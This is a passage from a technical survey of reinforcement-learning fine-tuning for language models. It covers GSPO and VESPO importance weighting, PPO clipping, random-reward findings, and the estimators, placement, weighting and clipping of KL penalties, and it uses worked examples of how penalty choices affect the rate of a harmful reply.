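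Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, gives each response a single weight but adjusts it for length:

s(y) = w(y)^(1/T) = exp(average log-ratio per token).

The weight s is the geometric mean of the response's token weights. GSPO applies the PPO clip to s, so it keeps or drops each response as a unit. The Qwen team normalises s to reduce variance and to keep its values in a similar range for responses of any length.

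GSPO's normalised weight differs from the true importance weight. Suppose every token has a log-ratio of 0.01. A response of 100 tokens has a true weight of e¹, or about 2.7, and one of 1,000 tokens has a true weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01.

GSPO also barely responds to a large change in the probability of one token. If one token out of 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, s is 1.005. The Qwen team sees this as an advantage because numerical errors in single tokens do little harm. But a real change in behaviour that depends on a single token, such as starting with "Sure" instead of a refusal, has just as little effect on s.

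For responses of a given length T, weighting by s is equivalent to sampling from a distribution proportional to μ^(1−1/T) · π^(1/T), where μ is the sampling model and π is the current model. At 1,000 tokens, this distribution's log-probabilities are 99.9% the sampling model's and 0.1% the current model's, so the weight corrects almost none of the difference between the two models.

The clip may therefore explain GSPO's success better than the weight does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with two versions of GSPO. Both clipped whole responses, but only one multiplied the gradient by s. Their reward curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but the overlap is expected when the weights are so close to 1.

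The Qwen team compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from the same base. GSPO scored higher on mathematics and programming benchmarks for the same amount of training, and it trained stably without the replay of sub-network choices that GRPO needed. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, which the Qwen team takes as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. The result also fits the view that GSPO works mainly by filtering out responses.

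*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same normalisation separately to each turn of an agent's work, such as one search query. In the paper's tests with a seven-billion-parameter model on search tasks, training was more stable this way than with token weights.

### VESPO

VESPO keeps the true whole-response weight and reduces the influence of extreme values smoothly. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, start from the observation that replacing w by some function φ(w) is equivalent to sampling from a different distribution, proportional to μ·φ(w). They look for the distribution that stays close to μ while favouring responses that the current model makes more likely, subject to a limit on its average weight. The solution, scaled so that φ(1) = 1, is

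φ(w) = w^a · exp(b·(1 − w)).

They chose a = 2 and b = 3 for responses with a positive advantage, and a = 3 and b = 2 for those with a negative advantage. The theory determines the form of φ but not these constants. Training was unstable when the positive-advantage constants were used for all responses, and slow when the negative-advantage constants were used for all responses.

| True weight w | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
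|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(w), positive advantage | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0000000002 |
| φ(w), negative advantage | 0.006 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.00002 |

Under VESPO, no response can count more than about 1.24 times as much as a fresh sample, so variance is not a problem, but the bias is large. A response that has become ten times as likely has almost no effect on the update, whereas with an ordinary cap of 10 it would count ten times as much as a fresh sample. VESPO is therefore closer to masking than to capping. For the 1,000-token responses with a χ² of 0.01 per token, only about a fifth of those with a positive advantage would have at least a tenth of a fresh sample's influence.

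Shen and colleagues nevertheless report strong results. They trained models on mathematics problems and varied the number of updates per batch of responses from 4 to 64, so that later updates used increasingly outdated samples. The next table gives Qwen3-30B-A3B's average percentage accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. SAPO smoothly reduces extreme token weights.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
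|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

VESPO's advantage was much smaller on other models. With eight updates per batch, it tied with SAPO at 60.9% on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and led GRPO 28.3% to 26.8% on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Shen and colleagues kept the recommended settings for the competing methods. They chose each method's best checkpoint by the same average accuracy they report, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

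They also tested the effect of software mismatch. GRPO's training reward levelled off at about 0.60, and either TIS or replaying the sub-network choices raised it. VESPO, with neither correction, matched GRPO with replay.

In another test, Shen and colleagues normalised VESPO's weight by length, as GSPO does, and the run collapsed at around step 350. They attribute the collapse to length normalisation letting long responses dominate the updates. A simpler possible cause is that the modified method suppressed almost nothing, because normalised weights are all close to 1, where φ is also close to 1. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

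### Which updates leave the optimal policy in place

If methods as biased as GSPO and VESPO train well, an unbiased gradient may be more than training needs. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, set a weaker requirement: the optimal policy must be a stationary point, so that training that has reached it does not move away. They consider updates of the form

average under μ of ω(y) · A(y) · ∇log π(y),

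where ω can be any weight that applies to the whole response. The advantage A(y) is R(y) − b, or, with KL regularisation, R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − b. The baseline b may depend on the prompt but not on the response.

A proof from October 2026 shows that without KL regularisation, the weights at the optimal policy must equal the true whole-response weights up to a constant factor for each prompt, except for responses whose reward equals the baseline. With KL regularisation, the baseline can instead equal the optimal regularised value. At the optimum, this value is the average of R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses to the prompt.

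The second possibility works because KL regularisation makes the returns of all responses equal under the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, a right answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy is then right 88% of the time. The regularised return is 1 − 0.5·log(0.88/0.5) for a right answer and 0 − 0.5·log(0.12/0.5) for a wrong one, both about 0.72. Subtracting the average return leaves every response with an advantage of zero, so the update is zero whichever model produced the responses and however the program weights them.

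Capped whole-response weights belong to this class of updates. Under KL regularisation, a cap cannot move the optimum if the baseline is right, for much the same reason that truncated weights are harmless in Retrace, but with a different baseline, a cap that affects only some responses does move it. The optimal policy then spreads its probability over every response the reference model can produce, and the capped weights are no longer proportional to the true ones.

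Without KL regularisation, a cap does less damage than the theorem might suggest. If there is one best response, the optimal policy gives it all the probability. Every other response has a weight of zero, so capping the one remaining weight only changes the constant factor. If several responses are equally good, a cap can shift probability among them, but this does not lower the expected reward.

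Keeping the optimum stationary doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, since an update that is always zero also keeps it stationary. Cao and colleagues do prove a guarantee for the policy that minimises the variance of the regularised return, and the KL-based update follows the gradient of that variance. The guarantee requires samples that cover everything any candidate policy might do. Lowering the baseline by a small constant means the samples need to cover only the policy one wants to match, but it also moves the optimum slightly.

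The argument for KL regularisation also assumes that the same action always has the same outcome. That holds for writing text, but not for an agent whose tools or users respond unpredictably. Standard GRPO differs from the update in the theorem because it uses token weights, divides the advantages by their standard deviation, and usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term, which requires its own estimate from samples.

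### What the PPO clip limits

The PPO clip depends on both the sign of the advantage and the side of the range on which the token's weight falls. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token's gradient has the following multiplier:

| | Weight below 0.8 | Weight from 0.8 to 1.2 | Weight above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | w | w | 0 |
| Negative advantage | 0 | w | w, with no upper limit |

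The zeros mark the two cases in which the token's probability has already moved far enough in the favoured direction. In the other two corners of the table, the probability has moved the wrong way and the gradient pushes it back. This push is weak when the advantage is positive, because the multiplier is below 0.8, but it has no upper limit when the advantage is negative, so a single token can dominate a batch.

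Clipping does not limit how far the model moves. When it removes a token's gradient, it does not bring that token's weight back into the range, and the gradients of other tokens still change the same parameters. On the first update after sampling, all the weights are 1 if the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, so clipping has no effect however large the step is.

The clip also depends only on the sampled token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes that token's ratio as a noisy, single-sample estimate of the divergence between the two models. It argues that the clip restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0013, its weight is 1.3 and it loses its gradient, although the probability has changed by only 0.0003. A fall from 0.9 to 0.73 is a much larger change, 0.17, but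 the weight is 0.81 and the token keeps its gradient.

Small changes in the probability of each token also multiply across a response. If every token in a 100-token response has a weight of 1.2, no token's weight exceeds the limit, but the whole response has become about 80 million times as likely.

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues describe a training collapse that clipping did not prevent. They used token-level PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Shortly before step 250, the importance weights of tokens that only mark the output format became highly variable. The model then increasingly failed to follow the format, its share of valid searches fell sharply, and the gradient exploded.

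*TROLL* calls the clip a crude approximation to a limit on KL divergence and replaces it with a projection that enforces such a limit for each token. The divergence over the whole response can still grow with its length.

### Can clipping explain gains from random rewards?

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen-Math models improved markedly on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training in which a coin flip decided the reward for each answer. Most other model families did not show this improvement. With random rewards, the advantage is independent of the answer and averages zero, so the expected gradient without clipping is zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the PPO clip, which treats positive and negative advantages differently.

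They argue that the upper limit favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its weight reaches 1.2, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards would then reinforce what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen-Math might include useful ways of solving problems.

Two other groups disputed this account. Wu and colleagues found evidence that Qwen-Math had already been trained on MATH500 problems, and suggested that random rewards mostly reinforced memorised answers. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement in their experiments, and performance sometimes declined. They attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

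In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (December 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in several independent runs with the clip and several without it. They used groups of 16 answers, a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 and no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH500 often rose without the clip and sometimes fell with it, which is strong evidence that the gains do not require clipping.

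Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large on average as the clip's correction to it. But this compares absolute sizes, and with random rewards the unclipped part averages out to zero over many updates, while a small correction that always points the same way would accumulate. The calculation also uses the learning rate as the step size of an idealised update to the token probabilities, which a real optimiser doesn't follow exactly.

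The clip did have a consistent effect on entropy, which fell throughout training with the clip and rose without it. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts a rise without clipping only if the model already strongly favours some options. With two tokens to choose from, for example, one must have a probability above about 82%. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in some where it rose, so lower entropy does not explain the gains either.

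The clip also kept training stable. Without it, a distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150. With the clip, the same model also improved under random rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains.

Chen and colleagues conclude that test-set contamination can't explain the gains. The smaller Qwen model's failure suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce them. The Llama result is weaker evidence for their conclusion, because the paper notes that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH500.

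Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. For a group of G answers, k of them correct, they calculate how much total advantage the correct answers lose on average when rewards are random instead of accurate. The loss is k(G − k)/G, which falls as k rises above half the group. But k(G − k)/G is also the total advantage that accurate rewards would give the correct answers, so random rewards leave them with none on average. This may explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but not why accuracy goes up.

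## Computing the KL penalty from samples

GRPO adds the KL penalty to its objective as a separate term. The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so the program estimates it by averaging a formula over the responses it trains on. Researchers have usually chosen this formula for how accurately it estimates the divergence. But the penalty affects the model only through its gradient, and a formula with the right average can have a gradient that is wrong or zero.

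### Three formulas

Let r = π_ref(y)/π(y), the probability of a response under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely cited blog post, sets out three formulas:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the current model's responses is exactly right. Single values can be negative, however, which makes the average noisy. k2 is never negative, but its average is a different quantity, close to the KL divergence only when the two models are close.

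k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This addition averages zero under the current model, because Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so k3 has the right average too. It is also never negative, since log r is at most r − 1.

Schulman compared the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With the means 0.1 apart, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. k2 overestimated the divergence by 0.2% on average, and by 25% when the means were 1 apart. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2. The post does not discuss gradients.

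Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 can be severely biased or have infinite variance when the two models differ in their tails. Suppose the reference model refuses a request half the time and the current model refuses it 0.1% of the time. A refusal then has r = 500, and the standard deviation of k3 is about 70 times that of k1. If truncated sampling removes the refusal, r no longer averages 1, and k3 gives 0.19 when the true divergence is 0.69.

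### From the value to the gradient

The KL divergence depends on the current model twice, through the log-ratio and through how often each response occurs. By the product rule, the gradient of the average of any formula k therefore has two parts:

∇(average of k under π) = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log π.

The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts, ∇k and k·∇log π, and training programs usually compute only one of them. If k is in the loss, automatic differentiation gives only ∇k, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. If k is in the reward, the program subtracts β·k from the reward as a fixed number, which gives only the k·∇log π part. Early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback put k1 in the reward, and GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss.

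For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π, because the reference model is fixed. Its average over samples from π is Σ π·∇log π = Σ ∇π = 0, since the probabilities add up to 1. So k1 in the loss has no effect on average, and its gradient does not involve the reference model. The other part must then be the whole KL gradient, so putting k1 in the reward is correct.

Differentiating k2 gives ∇k2 = log(π/π_ref)·∇log π, the same gradient that k1 gives when it is used in the reward. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the correct gradient, although its value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

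For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − r)·∇log π. The 1 averages to zero as before, leaving −Σ π_ref·∇log π. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse".)

The next table treats a response as a single choice and assumes fresh samples from the current model. Its last column gives the slope of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the harmful reply in the two-outcome example, where the reference model's harm rate is 0.00001 and the current model's is 0.001. A larger slope means the penalty pushes the harm rate down more strongly.

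| Formula and placement | Average gradient | Slope in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.0046 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.0046 |
| k3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.0010 |
| k3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.0036 |

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that when k3 is used in the loss, all of its restraint on the model comes from the added term r − 1, which Schulman included only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant λ leaves the average value of the formula unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by λ. With λ = 0, k3 becomes k1 and the restraint disappears.

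### What each penalty restrains

KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the current model's responses, so it grows when the current model often gives responses that the reference model rarely gave. The reverse direction, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses and grows when the current model stops giving some of them.

For a single response, the correct gradient multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π_ref), while using k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. If the response has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, these multipliers are 4.6 and 0.99. At 10,000 times as likely, they are 9.2 and 0.9999. The k3 multiplier never exceeds 1, however much more likely the response becomes.

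This limit matters if the reward is wrong. Suppose a faulty reward model scores the harmful reply 1 and the harmless one 0, and β is 0.2. Under the intended penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β), where R is the reward. Tang and Munos give the best policy under the opposite divergence as β·π_ref/(λ − R), where λ is now the constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. From a starting value of 0.001%, the harm rate rises to about 0.15% under the intended penalty and to 80% with k3 in the loss. With β = 1, the harm rates are about 0.003% and 0.3%.

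k3 in the loss does more to prevent forgetting. If the reference model refuses a request half the time, never refusing it costs only 0.69 under KL(π‖π_ref) but an infinite amount under KL(π_ref‖π). In practice, this protection is erratic. Once refusals have become rare, the program seldom samples one, and when it does, the multiplier is enormous. At a refusal rate of 0.1% it is −499, against −6.2 for the correct gradient.

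k3 in the reward is worse than either, because it works against the reference model on exactly these responses. The rare refusal has a k3 of about 493, which the program subtracts (times β) from its reward. Training then makes the refusal rarer still, which raises k3 further.

Tang and Munos tested the loss versions in simulations with 100 possible responses. When they minimised the divergence alone, using k1 in the loss let the divergence grow, probably because the gradient of k1 was pure noise. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, training with k3 in the loss converged to the best policy for the opposite divergence.

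With language models, the difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient depended on how far apart the models were. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and plotted its reward against its divergence from the reference. At β = 0.001, the two methods gave similar curves. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference that the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them, which started out large. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

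Liu and colleagues compared the placements on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with fresh samples and β = 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty, as the theory predicts. Using k2 or k3 in the loss limited the model's drift from the reference model, but k2 kept it closer and gave steadier rewards.

### One token or the whole response

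The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens, given the text before each one. Its gradient is not the sum of the tokens' gradients, because each token also affects which text comes later. Tang and Munos give the full gradient as the average of

Σ_t (log-ratio of token t + log-ratios of all later tokens) · ∇log π(token t).

A penalty computed separately for each token keeps only the log-ratio of token t.

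Suppose the current model and the reference model are equally likely to begin a reply with "Sure", but each of the next 49 tokens has an average log-ratio of 0.1. The whole-response penalty multiplies the gradient for "Sure" by 4.9 on average, which discourages the model from beginning with that word. The token-level penalty multiplies the same gradient by zero and acts only on the tokens that follow.

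Most programs apply k2 in the loss to each token separately, which gives the correct token-level gradient but not the full gradient. Liu and colleagues' proof that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward treats the whole response as a single action. To get the full gradient from k2, a program would have to add up the tokens' log-ratios before squaring. Using k1 in the reward gives the full gradient if each token's update includes the penalties of all later tokens, as it does with ordinary rewards.

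k3 in the loss becomes harder to interpret. For each token it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), but the preceding text comes from the current model, not the reference model. Tang and Munos point out that this isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, nor even part of one.

In the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model, the whole-response gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. Removing the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which only add noise, sped up the reduction further.

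### GRPO's missing weight

So far the samples have come from the current model. GRPO samples from a slightly older version and corrects for this by applying importance weights to the reward term, but not to k3. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify the resulting gradient as biased for the intended off-policy objective.

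Descriptions of the method often omit this. *expo* (2026), a paper on a GRPO variant, calls the unweighted k3 unbiased even though the variant samples from the old policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) specifies that the unweighted k3 is unbiased when the responses come from the current model.

Without the weight, each token counts μ/π times as much as it should. The penalty is therefore too weak on tokens that have become more likely since sampling and too strong on tokens that have become less likely. In the two-outcome example, if the sampling model is also the reference model, the harmful reply counts a hundredth as much as it should. The penalty's slope is then 0.00001, compared with 0.0010 with fresh samples and 0.0046 for the correct penalty. The error is much smaller in ordinary GRPO training, because the sampling model is only a few updates old and most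 token weights are close to 1.

Old samples cause a worse problem when k1 is in the loss. The average gradient is then the average of ∇log π under the sampling model, which is minus the gradient of KL(μ‖π). Minimising this loss makes the sampled responses less likely, so it drives the current model away from the sampling model. In the example the slope is −0.0010, so minimising the penalty raises the harm rate.

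When k1 is in the reward, the penalty automatically gets the same importance weight as the reward and goes through the same PPO clip. If a token's advantage is still positive after the penalty and its weight exceeds 1.2, the clip removes its whole gradient, including the part from the penalty that pushed the token's probability down.

Off-policy samples don't necessarily change the optimum, though. Tang and Munos note that the squared log-ratio, averaged under any sampling model, is the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This agrees with the result of Cao and colleagues in the previous section, where the update at the optimum was zero whatever the weights. The guarantee applies to whole responses, so an ordinary token-level k2 does not have it.

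### The correction in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 for each token by the token's weight w = π/μ. This corrects the average value, and it also corrects the gradient, for a reason that is easy to miss. The weight itself depends on the current model, and ∇w = w·∇log π, so

∇(w·k3) = w·k3·∇log π + w·(1 − r)·∇log π = w·log(π/π_ref)·∇log π.

The sum k3 + 1 − r simplifies to −log r, which gives the correct token-level gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), written as an average under the sampling model. The weight supplies the part of the gradient that automatic differentiation would otherwise omit.

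This also works with fresh samples, where the weight is exactly 1 but its gradient is not zero, so leaving the weight out changes the update. Treating the weight as a constant would correct for the old samples, but the update would again follow the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

DeepSeek's engineers were mainly concerned about tokens that the current model has made much less likely than the reference model. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under both the sampling and reference models and 0.0001 under the current one, the original k3 multiplies its gradient by −999. With the importance weight, the multiplier is 0.001 × (−6.9), or about −0.007. The engineers report that the large multipliers make training noisy and unstable, but they don't include a comparison run that isolates the effect of the correction.

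The correction is unbiased for each token, given the text before it. Like any per-token weight, it does not correct for changes in the probability of that text. It also leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

### Capping the weight in the penalty

The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not cap the weight. Its mask drops some responses with negative advantages from the reward term, but not from the penalty. But a program that caps its weights for the reward may well reuse the capped weights for the penalty. The next table shows the effect in the two-outcome example, where the true divergence is 0.0036 and all the responses come from the reference model.

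| Average value | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 0.0036 | 0.0106 | 0.0036 |
| Weights capped at 10 | −0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.00036 |
| No weights | −0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

By the capping formula, the cap lowers the average by the excess weight times the penalty formula's value for the harmful reply. k3 is never negative, so capping can only lower its average, which here falls to a tenth of the true divergence. k1 is positive for the harmful reply and slightly negative for the harmless one. The cap removes most of the positive contribution and none of the negative one, so the average of k1 drops below zero.

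A KL divergence can't be negative, so an engineer who logs k1 and sees a negative average can tell that something is wrong, provided the batch is large enough to rule out chance. The k3 estimator is attractive because it's never negative, but this also hides the missing weight, since the k3 figure looks like an ordinary small divergence.

Capping can bias the gradient more than the value. A capped weight is constant, so it no longer supplies the missing part of the gradient. The harmful reply's multiplier falls from w·log(π/π_ref), or about 460, to c·(1 − r), or 9.9. The slope falls from 0.0046 to 0.0001, a factor of 46, although the cap reduced the weight only tenfold. With k1 in the reward, capping the weight reduces the slope only tenfold, because the log-ratio is already a fixed multiplier.

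Capping the weights can even reverse the gradient of weighted k1 in the loss. With full weights this gradient is also correct, since ∇(w·k1) = w·(k1 + 1)·∇log π and the w·∇log π term averages to zero. With capped weights, that term no longer averages to zero. In the example the slope becomes −0.0009, so minimising the capped penalty would raise the harm rate.

In all these cases, tokens lose weight when the current model has made them much more likely since sampling. When the sampling model is close to the reference model, these are the changes the penalty is meant to limit.

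### Training runs with each placement

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of these choices. It tests k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, and takes the whole-response KL(π‖π_ref) as the intended penalty. Only k1 in the reward has the correct gradient for that penalty.

One study began with a small model of binary sequences whose exact gradient could be calculated. Putting k1 in the reward gave little bias, and putting k3 in the reward gave the most.

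They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, using fresh samples, five responses per problem and penalty strengths β of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results were:

| Placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable | stable |
| k1 in the loss | unstable at some strengths | unstable except at β = 0.1 |
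| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | stable | stable |

For the Qwen runs with k1 in the loss, a figure caption in the paper lists β = 0.1 as unstable, while the text lists it as stable. The stable runs had similar accuracy to a run without a penalty.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable placements on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training data did not cover. At β = 0.05, both models were more accurate with k1 in the reward. The relative gains over the other placement were 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy in both placements.

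Shah and colleagues also tested a version that kept the k3 formula but corrected its gradient. They added k3 to both the reward and the loss, each of which supplies one part of the gradient, and trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This method outperformed k3 in the loss alone and had the best accuracy on the science questions, but k1 in the reward was best on mathematics.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on CodeIO, a task in which the model predicts a program's output from its input or the reverse. Training without a penalty worked better than training with one at β = 0.1. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward tended to lower performance.

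For off-policy training, they used an asynchronous system to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (β = 0.005, up to 350 steps) and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. In the final tests of the MATH model, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss on every task.

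All four penalties were biased in the asynchronous runs. The k1 penalty in the reward had token weights, which do not fully correct a whole-response penalty, and the k3 penalty in the loss had no weights. Evidently, a badly weighted penalty can still stabilise training. The runs can't show whether k1 did better because of its gradient or because of its weights.

### Does an unbiased gradient help?

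Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. Training collapsed when k3 was in the reward, which supports their conclusion because k3's bias there pushes rare responses the wrong way, although its high variance may also have contributed. The test with k3 in both the reward and the loss is better evidence because it changes only whether the gradient is complete, but it covers one model at one penalty strength.

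The instability of k1 in the loss is weaker evidence. With fresh samples, it gives the same average gradient as no penalty, so bias alone can't explain why training with it was less stable than training without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability. Liu and colleagues saw no instability at β = 0.5 with their smaller model, so the noise is not always harmful.

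The comparison between the two stable placements has a different weakness, because they restrain the model with different strengths at the same β. Tang and Munos avoided this by comparing rewards at the same divergence, and found little difference when the models were close. Shah and colleagues also measured KL(π_ref‖π) and found it lower with k3 in the loss, as the theory predicts, but they say this doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

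More importantly for safety, these experiments mostly measure how well the model solves problems with checkable answers, where it has little opportunity to exploit the reward. The science questions test whether the model keeps other skills, which is closer to the penalty's purpose. None of the runs tests whether k3 in the loss lets a rare harmful behaviour become more common, as it does in the calculation with the faulty reward model.

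A correct formula can also fail because of how the training algorithm uses it. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, on mathematics. All three collapsed when the KL penalty was in the reward but trained successfully when it was in the loss.

Yao and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by β times their log-ratios. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so small differences in log-ratio can produce differences in advantage as large as those usually found between right and wrong answers. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why k1 in the reward worked for them.

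Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, normalises the rewards, then subtracts β times the summed log-ratios of the current and later tokens. This restores the whole-response gradient without the distortion. The next table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, for two of the six benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
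| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO did best on all six benchmarks with the largest model. With the four-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty in the loss was ahead on four of the six, even though its gradient omits each token's effect on later tokens. Two of those four leads were less than half a point.

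## Clipping the log-ratio inside the KL penalty

All the penalty formulas above depend on the log-ratio ℓ = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which can be very large for a few responses. In a batch of 1,024 responses, a single log-ratio of 50 adds 0.05 to the average, possibly more than all the other responses combined. Log-ratio clipping replaces ℓ with the nearest value between −τ and τ. Extreme responses then add less noise to the penalty, but the average is no longer the KL divergence.

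Fresh samples don't remove this bias, because a log-ratio can be extreme even when every importance weight is 1.

### Which way the penalty moves

Clipping large positive values of ℓ lowers the average, and clipping large negative values raises it, but the second effect is small with fresh samples. The log-ratio is below −t only where π(y) is less than e^(−t)·π_ref(y), so π gives those outputs a total probability of at most e^(−t). Clipping at −τ can therefore raise the average by at most e^(−τ), which is about 0.00005 for τ = 10. Clipping at τ can lower the average by any amount, so any substantial error makes the penalty too weak.

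In the two-outcome example, the reference model's harm rate is 0.00001 and the current model's is 0.001, so the harmful reply has a log-ratio of 4.6. Clipping at τ = 2 lowers the average log-ratio from 0.0036 to 0.0010. At τ = 0.5 the average is −0.0005, so the model would get a small bonus for having drifted from the reference.

The effect on the gradient depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the clipped log-ratio acts as a smaller fixed number. In the loss, automatic differentiation gives a clipped response zero gradient, because a small change in π doesn't change a clipped value. The next table shows the slope of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the harmful reply, as in the previous section.

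| Formula and placement | No clipping | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.0046 | 0.0020 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | −0.0010 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.0046 | 0.000001 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

With k2 or k3 in the loss, clipping removes almost all the restraint on the harmful reply, even though it lowers the average value of k1 by only about 70%. With k1 in the loss, the gradients from the harmful and harmless replies normally cancel. Clipping removes the harmful reply's gradient but leaves the harmless reply's, so minimising the penalty raises the harm rate.

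### Three sources of error

Tang and colleagues analyse how far the objective computed from a batch can be from the one a developer wants, which uses the true reward and the exact KL divergence. Their batch has n prompts with K fresh responses each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three errors:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ)·α, where α = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK));
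- reward-shift error: √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its own training data, where χ² is the divergence of the current model's prompts and responses from those data;
- clipping error: β · average under π of (|ℓ| − τ)₊.

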